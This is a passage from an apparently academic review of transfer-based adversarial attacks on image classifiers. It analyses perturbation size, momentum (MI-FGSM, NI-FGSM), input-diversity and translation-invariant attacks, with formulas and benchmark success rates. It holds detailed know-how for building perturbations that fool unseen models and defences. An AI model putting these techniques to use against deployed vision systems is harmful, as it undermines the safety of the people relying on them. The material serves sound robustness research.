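Iterative attacks often use much less of the allowed perturbation because their steps can cancel out. The Wang benchmark, for example, uses ten steps of 1.6. A pixel value that always moves in the same direction ends 16 away from where it began, but one that moves up or down at random would typically end only 1.6 × √10, or about 5, away.

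*Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports an RMSE of about 7 for PGD at ε = 16 and about 12 for versions of PGD with momentum. So at the same ε, the momentum attacks make an overall change about 70% larger than PGD's, and FGSM makes one about 130% larger. Chen and colleagues suspected that these larger changes partly explained why the attacks transfer better.

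To test the idea, they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images with seven optimisers, skipping images that the surrogate already got wrong. The optimisers were plain gradient descent, ordinary momentum, Nesterov momentum, Adam, two relatives of Adam (L-Adam and AdaBelief) and M-SVAG. Four convolutional networks served as surrogates, and the nine targets included three adversarially trained models. The budget was always 16, and every attack stopped once the surrogate's loss reached the same fixed level. In principle, the attacks were therefore equally successful on the surrogate and differed only in how they reached that loss.

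The Adam family made the largest perturbations, and these transferred best. Ordinary and Nesterov momentum made the smallest, and these transferred worst. Gradient descent and M-SVAG were in between. Gradient descent's perturbations had the larger RMSE, but M-SVAG's transferred better. The order was much the same for all four surrogates.

Momentum attacks have a larger RMSE than PGD in ordinary use, but momentum came last here. The stopping rule is a likely reason. Momentum usually raises the surrogate's loss faster, so a momentum attack that stops at a fixed loss has less time to move the pixels.

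A correlation across seven optimisers, three of them close relatives, is fairly weak evidence. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the size directly by adding a reward for distance to the loss:

$$L'(f(x),y) = L(f(x),y) + \gamma \lVert x - x_{org} \rVert_2$$

Here x_org is the original image and γ sets the strength of the reward. They again stopped at the same value of the ordinary loss L. The perturbations became larger, and transfer improved for every optimiser on every surrogate.

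In the last test, they tuned the attacks and stopped each one when its RMSE reached 15. For each surrogate, the success rates were then nearly the same across optimisers.

These experiments make a good case that L2 size has an effect of its own, but the last test is less decisive than it looks. With a limit of 16, an RMSE of 15 means the average squared change is 88% of the maximum. The change to almost every pixel value must be at or near the limit, so the attacks can differ little except in the sign of each change. A comparison at an RMSE of 7 would have let them differ much more.

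The stopping rule is also not entirely clear. The paper gives 0.03 as the usual value of the surrogate's loss. If this were the cross-entropy of the correct label, the surrogate would still give that label a probability of 97%, and the attack would have failed, so the loss must follow another convention that the paper does not explain.

The paper's advice to report the L2 size alongside the L∞ budget is still sound. Otherwise, a perturbation can seem to have a better direction when it is only larger in L2.

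### Equal size, unequal transfer

FGSM transfers much worse than MEF, an attack that searches for flat regions of the loss, even though no attack under an L∞ limit can make a noticeably larger L2 change than FGSM does. In tests by Wang and colleagues, VGG-16 misclassified 54.6% of the images perturbed by FGSM and 95.3% of those perturbed by MEF. The gap was wider on the transformer Swin, at 19.4% against 88.3%. Both attacks had a budget of 16/255, so MEF's advantage cannot come from a larger perturbation.

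The comparison does not show that size is unimportant, because FGSM's perturbations also point in a poor direction. Even the surrogate model used to compute them misclassified only about half of the perturbed images. A large perturbation helps much more if it points in a useful direction.

Tao and colleagues made a similar comparison at 8/255, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and 1,000 images that the models classify correctly. They measured how much the images changed with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's internal features on the clean and perturbed images. A higher FID means a larger change. Like L2 size, FID can distinguish between attacks that share an L∞ budget.

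| Attack | FID | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 11.7 | 24.9% | 13.5% |
| PGD | 13.0 | 20.6% | 12.2% |
| AdaGrad | 13.5 | 28.4% | 14.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 30.3 | 47.2% | 26.0% |
| PGN | 56.4 | 77.3% | 44.8% |
| NCS | 60.7 | 80.2% | 49.5% |
| RAP | 68.0 | 67.4% | 38.5% |
| ANDA | 78.8 | 81.9% | 44.1% |

The attacks that transfer well also change the images more, so some of their improvement comes with visible distortion, but the relation is loose. RAP has a higher FID than NCS and PGN but transfers worse than both. AdaGrad, which scales each step by past gradients instead of keeping only the sign, beats PGD by almost 8 points on DenseNet-121 with nearly the same FID.

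*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) provides another rough check, in malware detection. It compares FGSM and PGD using a neural network as the surrogate and a random forest as the target. FGSM transferred better at every budget, but PGD's perturbations were 21.4% smaller on average, so comparing the two at equal budgets gives FGSM an advantage.

The published figures allow a rough correction for size. If that average applies at PGD's best budget, 0.20, PGD's perturbations there were about as large as FGSM's at 0.157. FGSM's best success rate was 52.89%, at the slightly smaller budget of 0.15, compared with 45.19% for PGD at 0.20. So FGSM still seems to lead by nearly 8 points when the perturbations are about the same size.

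Yu and colleagues go further and report "little correlation between transferability and L2-norm". They used seven surrogates, four convolutional networks and three transformers, and selected 5,000 images that all seven classified correctly. They ran each attack for 40 steps at 16/255. The targets also included spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, and dynamic networks, which can process parts of an image in several stages.

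Yu and colleagues' findings don't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues', because the two studies compared different things. Chen and colleagues kept the surrogate fixed and varied only the optimiser, while Yu and colleagues also varied the surrogate and included attacks that transform the image, change the loss or alter how gradients pass through the network. The choice of surrogate alone can hide an effect of size. In Yu and colleagues' tests, perturbations computed on Inception-v3 had the largest L2 norm, yet under PGD they fooled on average only 2.4 of the 18 models, including Inception-v3 itself, while those from the other three convolutional surrogates fooled between 4.2 and 5.5.

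There may also be a statistical reason. Yu and colleagues suggest that different attacks on the same surrogate produced perturbations with fairly similar L2 norms. If so, a correlation between those norms and transfer would be hard to detect even if a larger change in size had a strong effect.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

FGSM, PGD and most transfer attacks maximize the surrogate's error within a fixed limit on perturbation size. Minimum-distance attacks instead look for the smallest perturbation that makes the surrogate err. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (Idika and Akturk, 2021) describes several. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear to estimate the shortest distance to another class. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the least noise that changes the prediction. Decoupled Direction and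 Norm (DDN) adjusts the perturbation's direction and length separately and is faster than Carlini–Wagner.

These attacks are useful for finding out how fragile the surrogate is. They suit transfer less well, because the result may lie only just beyond the surrogate's decision boundary, while the target's boundary is somewhere else. (The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting that pushes the image further past the boundary.)

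The size of a minimum-distance perturbation depends on the surrogate, which can make transfer success rates misleading. A surrogate that is hard to fool requires a large perturbation, which will also fool many weaker models even if its direction is mediocre. If the surrogate is easily fooled, the perturbation is small and may fail on a harder target even if its direction is good.

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, tried to separate direction from size. They computed a perturbation on a surrogate, kept only its direction u, and moved the image along it until the target made a mistake:

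$$d = \min\{\delta : \text{the target misclassifies } x + \delta u\}$$

The method scales u so that the final perturbation has an RMSE of d, which requires knowing this distance exactly. A real attacker would have to estimate it by querying the target a few times, so this is not a pure transfer attack.

To judge whether a distance was good, Maho and colleagues compared it with two others for the same target. One came from a direct attack with access to the target's gradients. The other came from a query attack, which sees only the target's answers and had 2,000 queries to work with. Their score is

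$$T = \frac{\sum_j \left(d_j^{query} - d_j^{transfer}\right)}{\sum_j \left(d_j^{query} - d_j^{direct}\right)}$$

where j runs over the images. A score of 1 means that the transferred directions are as good as those of a direct attack, and 0 means that they are no better than those of the query attack. Negative scores are possible too.

They tested 48 ImageNet models on 100 images that all of them classified correctly. For one target, a small CoatLite transformer, the direct attack succeeded on half the images with an RMSE of 0.19, while the query attack needed 9.7. An attacker choosing a surrogate at random had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the query attack. Across all targets, a random surrogate gave an average score of −0.16, even with the input-diversity attack (DIM), which computes gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image. Choosing the best surrogate for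 each image raised this to 0.52.

To fool one transformer with a picture of a computer mouse, DIM needed a perturbation with an RMSE of 5.62 when it used the best surrogate, 35.9 with a randomly chosen one and 87.8 with the worst. A budget just large enough for the best surrogate's perturbation would have been far too small for the other two.

Maho and colleagues also ran the same test on attacks not designed for transfer. With the best surrogate for each image, the directions from PGD and I-FGSM both scored 0.29. BP, an attack designed to keep changes small, scored 0.27, which suggests that its directions were about as useful as PGD's once they were extended far enough. DeepFool scored only 0.03, so the short distance was not the only reason it transferred poorly.

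On images that needed only a small change, however, DeepFool and BP beat DIM. DIM's advantage came from the harder images.

In an appendix, Maho and colleagues varied the ε of the three transfer attacks and plotted success against the L2 size of the final perturbation. The curves for different ε were nearly the same, so a larger ε did not give these attacks a much better direction. This doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because the comparison holds the L2 size fixed. The result fits Chen and colleagues' argument quite well, since both suggest that the L∞ limit matters less than the overall change.

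### Some images are easier to attack

The threshold also depends on the image. Maho and colleagues found that when one attack needed a large change for a given image, surrogate and target, the others usually did too. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues studied this on a much larger scale in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They used the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven models all classified correctly, about 38% of the set. The models ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to two vision transformers.

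They attacked the images with PGD, MI-FGSM and Carlini–Wagner. They aimed each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class but counted any mistake by another model as a transfer. PGD and MI-FGSM had a budget of 38/255, more than twice the usual one. Each of the seven models could be the surrogate for the other six, so an image had 42 chances to transfer under each attack.

Averaged over the three attacks, 1,743 images transferred more than 25 times out of 42, and 585 transferred fewer than five times. Images that transferred more often also tended to need smaller changes, although Ozbulak and colleagues call the correlation mild.

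Even without an adversarial attack, random noise or a change of contrast within the same 38/255 limit made at least one model misclassify 9,615 of these images, about half the total. PGD perturbations of those images transferred much more often than perturbations of the rest.

A model's class probabilities before the attack give a rough indication of how vulnerable an input is. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the model's second-highest class probability by its highest, which gives a value near 1 when the model can hardly decide between two classes. For PGD, this ratio correlated at 0.58 with the number of transfers and at −0.64 with the L2 change needed. Many of the successful perturbations also led to a class close in meaning to the correct one, and a model that already nearly confuses two similar classes needs only a small change to switch between them.

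Benchmarks rarely use all the available images, and 1,000 is a common number. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of that size and found that the transfer rate between two models could differ by up to 12.5 points depending on the sample. The average perturbation size could differ by up to 1.01 in L2 norm and 8/255 in L∞ norm.

The 12.5-point spread between the highest and lowest samples is about what chance would produce. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error on 1,000 images is 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 samples should lie roughly 12 points apart. Most samples came close to the overall average, so a margin of about 3 points either way is more realistic for a single sample. Attacks tested on the same images share much of this sampling error, so comparing them is safer than comparing scores from two papers that used different sets of 1,000 images.

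## Why can many small steps transfer worse than one large step, and what does momentum change?

I-FGSM is a much stronger attack than FGSM on the surrogate but often a weaker one on other models. Kurakin and colleagues noticed this in 2016, when they tested FGSM, I-FGSM and the least-likely-class version of I-FGSM on four Inception networks at a budget of 16. The two iterative attacks took 20 steps of size 1. These are averages over the four surrogates and the twelve pairs of surrogate and target:

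| Attack | Error rate of the surrogate | Transfer rate | Error rate of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| I-FGSM | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative, least likely class | over 99% | 12% | 31% |

The more often an attack fooled the surrogate, the worse it transferred. The transfer rate overstates the gap, because the images that FGSM can flip are probably easier. The error rates in the last column avoid that problem but include mistakes on clean images, about 22% for these networks. After correction for these mistakes, FGSM flipped about 37% of the targets' correct answers and I-FGSM about 31%, a gap of 6 points rather than the 15 points between their transfer rates.

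The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate twice as often as FGSM, but FGSM fooled each of the 12 unseen models more often (54.6% against 36.5% on VGG-16, for example).

### Overfitting to the surrogate

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's particular parameters, but did not test the idea. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) gave a fuller version in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Two networks may have similar decision boundaries around an image, but each has small exceptional regions that the other lacks. FGSM uses a linear approximation of the loss and steps over such regions. I-FGSM moves wherever the surrogate's loss rises, so it can get stuck in one.

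In a one-pixel example, the surrogate's loss rises as the perturbation grows from 0 to 16, except for a dip between 4 and 7. The target's loss rises without a dip. FGSM goes straight to 16. I-FGSM, with steps of 1.6, moves to 1.6, 3.2 and then 4.8, where the surrogate's slope is negative, so it steps back to 3.2. It alternates between 3.2 and 4.8 for the rest of the attack, on either side of a peak that the target's loss doesn't have.

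If overfitting is the problem, attacking several surrogates at once should reduce it, because exploiting a quirk of one network won't help against the others. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the combination and tested the images on a fourth. I-FGSM beat FGSM on all four held-out networks, with success rates of 44% to 72% against 36% to 46%. With one surrogate, FGSM had won in 22 of 24 pairings. This is probably the best evidence for the overfitting account, because only the number of surrogates changed.

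Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, tried to measure overfitting in the perturbation itself. They asked how much the effect of each pixel's change depends on the other changes. Let v(S) be the highest wrong logit minus the correct one when the attacker applies only the changes in the set S. With Ω for the full set of n changes, the average interaction between two changes is

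$$\mathbb{E}[I] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[\big(v(\Omega)-v(\Omega\setminus\{i\})\big)-\big(v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)\big)\right]$$

The first difference is what change i adds when all the others are present, and the second is what it adds alone. The two are equal in a linear model with two classes, so the average is zero. A large positive average means that the changes work mainly in combination, and that combination may depend on details of the surrogate that another model lacks.

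The paper proves that several steps produce larger expected interactions than one step of roughly the same total size. The proof covers steps along the raw gradient, not the sign steps that FGSM and I-FGSM take. In experiments on four ImageNet networks, attack settings that produced larger interactions also transferred worse. The researchers stopped every attack at the same L2 size, so size can't explain the correlation. A follow-up, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), derives this negative relation mathematically, but only under two assumptions about what makes a perturbation transfer.

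Penalizing interactions during the attack, as the IR method does, improved transfer, which suggests that interactions matter. But Li and colleagues later outperformed IR by averaging gradients, so the interactions may be a result of noisy gradients rather than a separate cause of poor transfer.

### How many steps?

If small steps overfit, stopping early should help, and sometimes it does. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) used I-FGSM to attack Inception-v3 from a ResNet-50 surrogate, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attack succeeded on 37.1% of images with two steps but only 15.5% with twenty.

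Some of that decline may come from a smaller perturbation rather than from overfitting. I-FGSM normally divides the budget equally among its steps, so adding steps makes each one shorter, and steps in opposite directions cancel out. If every pixel's gradient had a random sign at each step, two steps of 8 would give an RMSE of about 11, while twenty steps of 0.8 would give only 3.6. Real gradients are more consistent than that, but the perturbation probably still shrinks as steps are added.

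More steps don't always reduce transfer. *LGV* (2022) collects many surrogates by continuing to train one network. In its tests, I-FGSM on the original network transferred best at around 50 steps for every target. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested an attack that combines momentum with randomly transformed images, and reports that 50 steps beat 10 by an average of 6.9% on undefended models. On adversarially trained models, success first rose and then fell as the number of steps grew. Larger steps worked better on the undefended models, and smaller steps worked better on the adversarially trained ones.

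*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), which introduces the RAP attack, found that success generally rose with more steps, up to 400. Most targeted attacks also improved when Suya and colleagues ran them for 100 steps instead of the usual 40. They recommend running an attack until its success rate levels off, which is practical in a benchmark but not for a real attacker.

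### Momentum

MI-FGSM, the method that Dong and colleagues proposed, steps along the sign of its running sum of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

The sum g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, prevents steps with large gradients from dominating g. The decay factor μ controls how quickly the weight of past gradients shrinks. At μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM. At μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally, and transfer was best near this value.

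These are some of the original success rates, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps for the iterative attacks:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's success on the unseen networks without weakening the attack on the surrogate. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's transfer gradually fell but MI-FGSM's stayed high. Their method won both the untargeted and targeted attack contests at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference.

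A two-pixel example shows what the running sum does. Take ten steps of 1.6 and μ = 1. The normalised gradient of the first pixel is always +0.5, so both attacks move that pixel by 16. The gradient of the second pixel alternates between +0.5 and −0.5:

| Step | Gradient, second pixel | Move by I-FGSM | Running sum | Move by MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +1.6 | 0.5 | +1.6 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
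| 3 | +0.5 | +1.6 | 0.5 | +1.6 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |

After ten steps, I-FGSM's perturbation is (16, 0) and MI-FGSM's is (16, 8). Momentum turned the perturbation by about 27° and increased its L2 norm from 16 to 17.9.

This example depends on the sum being exactly zero at every second step. With μ = 0.9, the sum would be slightly negative at those steps, and MI-FGSM would also end at (16, 0). An example in which the gradient is positive slightly more often than negative is less sensitive to μ. Suppose the signs of the second pixel's gradient are + + − + − + + − + −. I-FGSM moves the pixel up six times and down four times, and ends at 3.2. The running sum stays positive whether μ is 1 or 0.9, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up at every step and ends at 16.

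Momentum makes an attack's perturbation larger even when the gradients are pure noise. Ten I-FGSM steps in random directions give an RMSE of about 5. If each pixel's gradients were independent noise, MI-FGSM with μ = 1 would give about 12, because a running sum of random numbers tends to keep the same sign for several steps. Chen and colleagues measured a similar RMSE for momentum attacks. The larger perturbation therefore comes from the way momentum accumulates gradients, and doesn't show that the attack has found a better direction.

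### Looking ahead and averaging

NI-FGSM uses Nesterov acceleration. It computes the gradient at the point where the current momentum would take the image, x_t + αμg_t, so it can correct the step before taking it. Taken literally, the formula would hardly change anything, because after division by the L1 norm the look-ahead would shift a typical pixel value by less than a thousandth of a level. The software presumably divides by the average absolute gradient instead, which makes no difference to MI-FGSM because that method uses only the sign of its accumulated gradient.

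VMI-FGSM adds variance tuning. The "variance" here is the average gradient at random points near the image minus the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\nabla_{x'} L(f(x'),y)\right] - \nabla_x L(f(x),y)$$

The attack adds V to the current gradient before updating the momentum. In Wang and colleagues' version, the gradient at the image cancels out, leaving the average gradient of its neighbours. That fits Li and colleagues' finding that plain averaging does at least as well as variance tuning.

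EMI-FGSM, or enhanced momentum, also averages gradients, but it takes them at points along the direction of the previous step's average gradient.

AI-FGTM adapts Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks. It keeps one running sum, m, of the gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves each pixel by an amount proportional to

$$\tanh\left(\lambda\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\delta}\right)$$

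where λ sets the scale and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The tanh function runs smoothly from −1 to 1, so a pixel with a weak signal moves only a little, whereas the sign function would move it by a full step. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020), which introduces the method, explains that many accumulated gradients are still small in the first three steps, and that full sign steps enlarge the perturbation needlessly. AI-FGTM also makes its steps longer as the attack goes on.

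The benchmark gives these success rates in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Gradients per step | VGG-16 | Swin | Average, all 13 models | Average, 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 36.5 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| FGSM | 1 (single step) | 54.6 | 19.4 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| AI-FGTM | 1 | 52.9 | 25.8 | 36.3 | 31.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 57.9 | 28.1 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
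| NI-FGSM | 1 | 66.5 | 29.7 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| VMI-FGSM | about 20 | 70.8 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| EMI-FGSM | several | 84.7 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 50.9 |

Nesterov's look-ahead added almost 9 points on VGG-16 but less than 2 on Swin. The large gains came from the two methods that average several gradients per step, especially on the transformers. AI-FGTM scored below MI-FGSM, possibly because its tanh steps make smaller changes.

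### Do faster optimisers transfer better?

The table in Wang and colleagues' benchmark gives little support to a lesson they list, that attacks transfer better if their optimisation method converges faster. They cite the papers on NI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and AI-FGTM for this lesson, but AI-FGTM did worse than ordinary momentum in the table. I-FGSM also transferred worse than a single FGSM step, even though I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time and the single step fools it only half the time.

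In their 2025 paper, Tao, Long and colleagues tested two attacks designed to be as strong as possible against the surrogate, the model the attacker can access. APGD adjusts its step size based on the optimisation's progress, and AutoAttack combines several attacks, including APGD. APGD, AutoAttack and I-FGSM each fooled the surrogate, ResNet-34, on 99.6% of images. On the transformer Swin, APGD succeeded on 11.5% of images and AutoAttack on 10.7%, compared with 13.5% for I-FGSM. So better optimisation on the surrogate did not improve transfer to Swin.

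The paper's own attack, AdaMI, replaces the sign in MI-FGSM with a scaling based on past momentum. It raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM, but its success rate was only slightly higher, at 38.4% against 36.8% on Inception-v3 and 28.0% against 26.0% on Swin. Its perturbations were also more visible, with an FID of 34.6 against 30.3, and this larger change to the images could by itself explain such small gains.

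Tao, Dai and colleagues argue that the problem is sign steps that never get smaller. Since sign(g) = g/|g|, a sign step is the same as an ordinary gradient step with a separate step size of α/|gᵢ| for each pixel. Close to a peak the gradient shrinks, so this step size *grows* just when the attack should be settling down. Their remedy prevents each pixel's step size from ever increasing:

$$d_{t,i} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\right)$$

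where m is the momentum and d multiplies it in place of the sign function. They prove that the resulting attack converges at the best possible rate if the loss is concave, meaning that it has a single peak. This is a strong assumption for a neural network, even close to one image.

In their tests, the change raised MI-FGSM's success from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception-v3 and from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16, but only from 23.1% to 23.3% on the transformer PiT. Adding it to MEF, the attack that searches for flat regions, lowered success on the transformer ViT from 65.3% to 58.7%. The researchers also multiplied the basic step size by a tuned factor between 2 and 4. This lets pixels with strong gradients move further early in the attack, so the benefit may not come from the decay.

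Faster convergence therefore seems to predict transfer poorly. It measures how well an attack raises the surrogate's loss, and ten plain steps usually raise it enough already.

### Why does momentum help?

Dong and colleagues' main explanation is that momentum steadies the direction of the attack and lets it escape poor local maxima. In the example with the dip between 4 and 7, the running sum is still positive when the slope turns negative, so MI-FGSM crosses it and reaches 16. They also found a higher cosine between successive updates for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. But this is almost guaranteed, because with μ = 1 the tenth update shares nine of its ten gradients with the ninth. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but doesn't show that this is why the attack transfers.

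They also suggest that steadier steps make the perturbation's L2 size larger, and that this may help it transfer. The dip example fits this explanation just as well, because escaping the peak also moves the pixel from 3.2 to 16. An appendix repeats the attacks under an L2 limit, using several surrogates at once. With momentum, 81% to 90% of perturbations fooled the ordinary held-out networks, compared with 45% to 65% without it. But the limit doesn't make the perturbations equally large. Each step has a fixed L2 length, so ten steps reach the limit only if they all point the same way, and steps without momentum don't.

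Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM makes the largest perturbations but has a lower average success rate on unseen models than MI-FGSM (28.7% against 33.1%). Computation explains even less of the difference between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, since both compute one gradient per step and took 20.7 and 20.9 seconds in Tao, Long and colleagues' tests. The averaging methods compute extra gradients, which probably explains much of the gap between them and MI-FGSM.

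Wang, Ren and colleagues tested whether momentum helps only by protecting attacks that run for too long. They ran PGD and a momentum attack for 100 steps and scored each at its best step. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, momentum still led by 8 to 17 points on all seven targets, so stopping PGD at a better step would not have closed the gap.

In the 2026 results, however, I-FGSM with two steps succeeded on 37.1% of images on Inception-v3, slightly more than MI-FGSM's 36.3% with ten. By the random-sign estimate, their perturbations are also similar in size, with RMSEs of about 11 and 12. This comparison covers only one target and one surrogate, but it suggests that much of momentum's benefit to a ten-step attack comes from reducing cancellation between steps.

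Chen and colleagues' experiment at a fixed RMSE points to the same conclusion, although its limit meant the attacks could differ only a little. A cleaner test would keep only the sign of each pixel's change in the finished I-FGSM and MI-FGSM perturbations, and set the size of every change to the full 16. The two perturbations would then have the same L∞ and L2 size, so any remaining difference in transfer would have to come from the signs.

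## Why does randomly transforming the image during the attack help?

An attacker can randomly change the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions of the image. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known form of this method, the input-diversity attack, or DIM.

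### Resizing and padding

Each step of the attack has three parts:

1. With probability p, the attack enlarges the current image to a random size and pads it with zeros, so that the picture lands at a random position in a frame of fixed size. Otherwise it leaves the image alone.
2. It feeds the result to the surrogate and computes the loss. Resizing and padding are differentiable, so the chain rule gives a gradient for every pixel of the *untransformed* image.
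3. It moves those pixels by one ordinary step of I-FGSM or MI-FGSM and discards the transformed copy.

In the original tests, the images were 299 pixels wide, the enlarged copies up to 329 and the frame 330, with p = 0.5. Xie and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly, with a budget of 15. These are the success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

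| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% |
| I-FGSM with input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 99.9% | 63.9% | 59.4% | 47.9% |

Input diversity alone helped nearly as much as momentum, and combining the two worked much better than either. Input diversity also adds little computation, because the attack still computes one gradient per step, on an image with about 22% more pixels.

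Xie and colleagues also varied p in attacks on six networks at once. As p rose, the attacks succeeded more often on the held-out network and less often on the six surrogates, which fits the overfitting account. Even a small p gave a large gain in transfer.

### The general form

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) writes such attacks as the search for a perturbation δ that maximises the *expected* loss over random transformations T:

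$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_T\left[L(f(T(x+\delta)), y)\right]$$

An attack can estimate the gradient of this expectation by averaging over N transformed copies:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_t} L(f(T_k(x_t)), y)$$

DIM uses N = 1, although momentum still gives it some averaging over the transformations of successive steps.

The idea comes from data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly cropped, resized or flipped copies of its images so that it doesn't memorise their details. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) similarly describes the purpose in an attack as limiting how far a perturbation overfits to the surrogate. The analogy is imperfect because augmentation in training adds variety to a large set of real examples, whereas an attack with one surrogate has only one real model, however many copies of the image it makes.

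### Shifting the image and blurring the gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, considered only shifts. Let T_ij move the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, with each shift at most k pixels, and let the weights w_ij add up to 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the weighted loss is

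$$\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L(f(T_{ij}x), y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla L\,\big|_{T_{ij}x}\Big)$$

In words, the attack computes a gradient at each shifted image, moves that gradient back, and averages the results. With shifts of up to 7 pixels, this takes 225 gradients per step. To avoid the cost, Dong and colleagues assume that a slightly shifted image has nearly the same gradient as the original. Every term is then the *same* gradient moved by a different amount, and the sum is a blur:

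$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}(\nabla L) = W * \nabla L$$

Here W is the grid of weights, called a kernel, and * is convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack, known as TIM, needs only one gradient per step.

Dong and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that convolutional networks treat shifted images alike, and they checked that the loss changes smoothly over shifts of up to 10 pixels. But a network that treated shifted images exactly alike would produce no blur. If L(f(T_ij x), y) equalled L(f(x), y) for every image, the two would have the same gradient with respect to x, and averaging over shifts would change nothing. The gradient would move with the image, and moving it back would cancel the shift. A blur appears only if the gradient stays fixed on the pixel grid while the image moves. The check on the loss doesn't test that,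 so the case for TIM depends on its empirical results.

Blurring removes fine detail, or high frequencies, from the gradient. Suppose the gradient along a row of pixels is 1.2, −0.8, 1.2, −0.8 and so on. FGSM moves these pixels up, down, up, down. A blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ turns every entry into 0.2, so the attack moves all of them up. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, so blurring makes the perturbation smoother without making it smaller.

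FGSM is a useful test of smoothness because it changes nearly every value by the full budget with or without the blur. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, blurring raised FGSM's success rate from 2.1% to 18.4% against the denoising defence HGD, and from 7.0% to 22.3% against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. On ordinary networks, where Dong and colleagues used a smaller kernel, the gains were usually modest (from 35.9% to 37.3% on Inception-v4), although success on VGG-16 rose from 49.7% to 62.0%.

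This contrast doesn't show in the overall average of the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where TIM scores 38.8% and the MI-FGSM attack it builds on scores 38.3%. But TIM's blurring lowered the average on the seven unseen ordinary classifiers from 34.3% to 31.1% and raised it on the five defences from 31.5% to 37.7%. The largest gain was on the image-cleaning defence DiffPure (13.3% to 32.3%), and the largest loss was on the transformer Swin (28.1% to 19.0%).

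Dong and colleagues explain the advantage by the image regions that models rely on. In their example images, ordinary networks concentrated on similar regions and the defences on different ones, so a perturbation closely fitted to an ordinary surrogate would miss the regions a defence uses. Coarse patterns also survive the many defences that remove fine noise, but this simpler explanation can't account for the whole advantage. JPEG compression discards fine detail too, yet it showed the smallest gain from blurring FGSM among the eight defences, whichever surrogate the attack used.

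### Scaled copies, mixed images and shuffled blocks

Later attacks mostly average over several copies per step and differ in how they make them.

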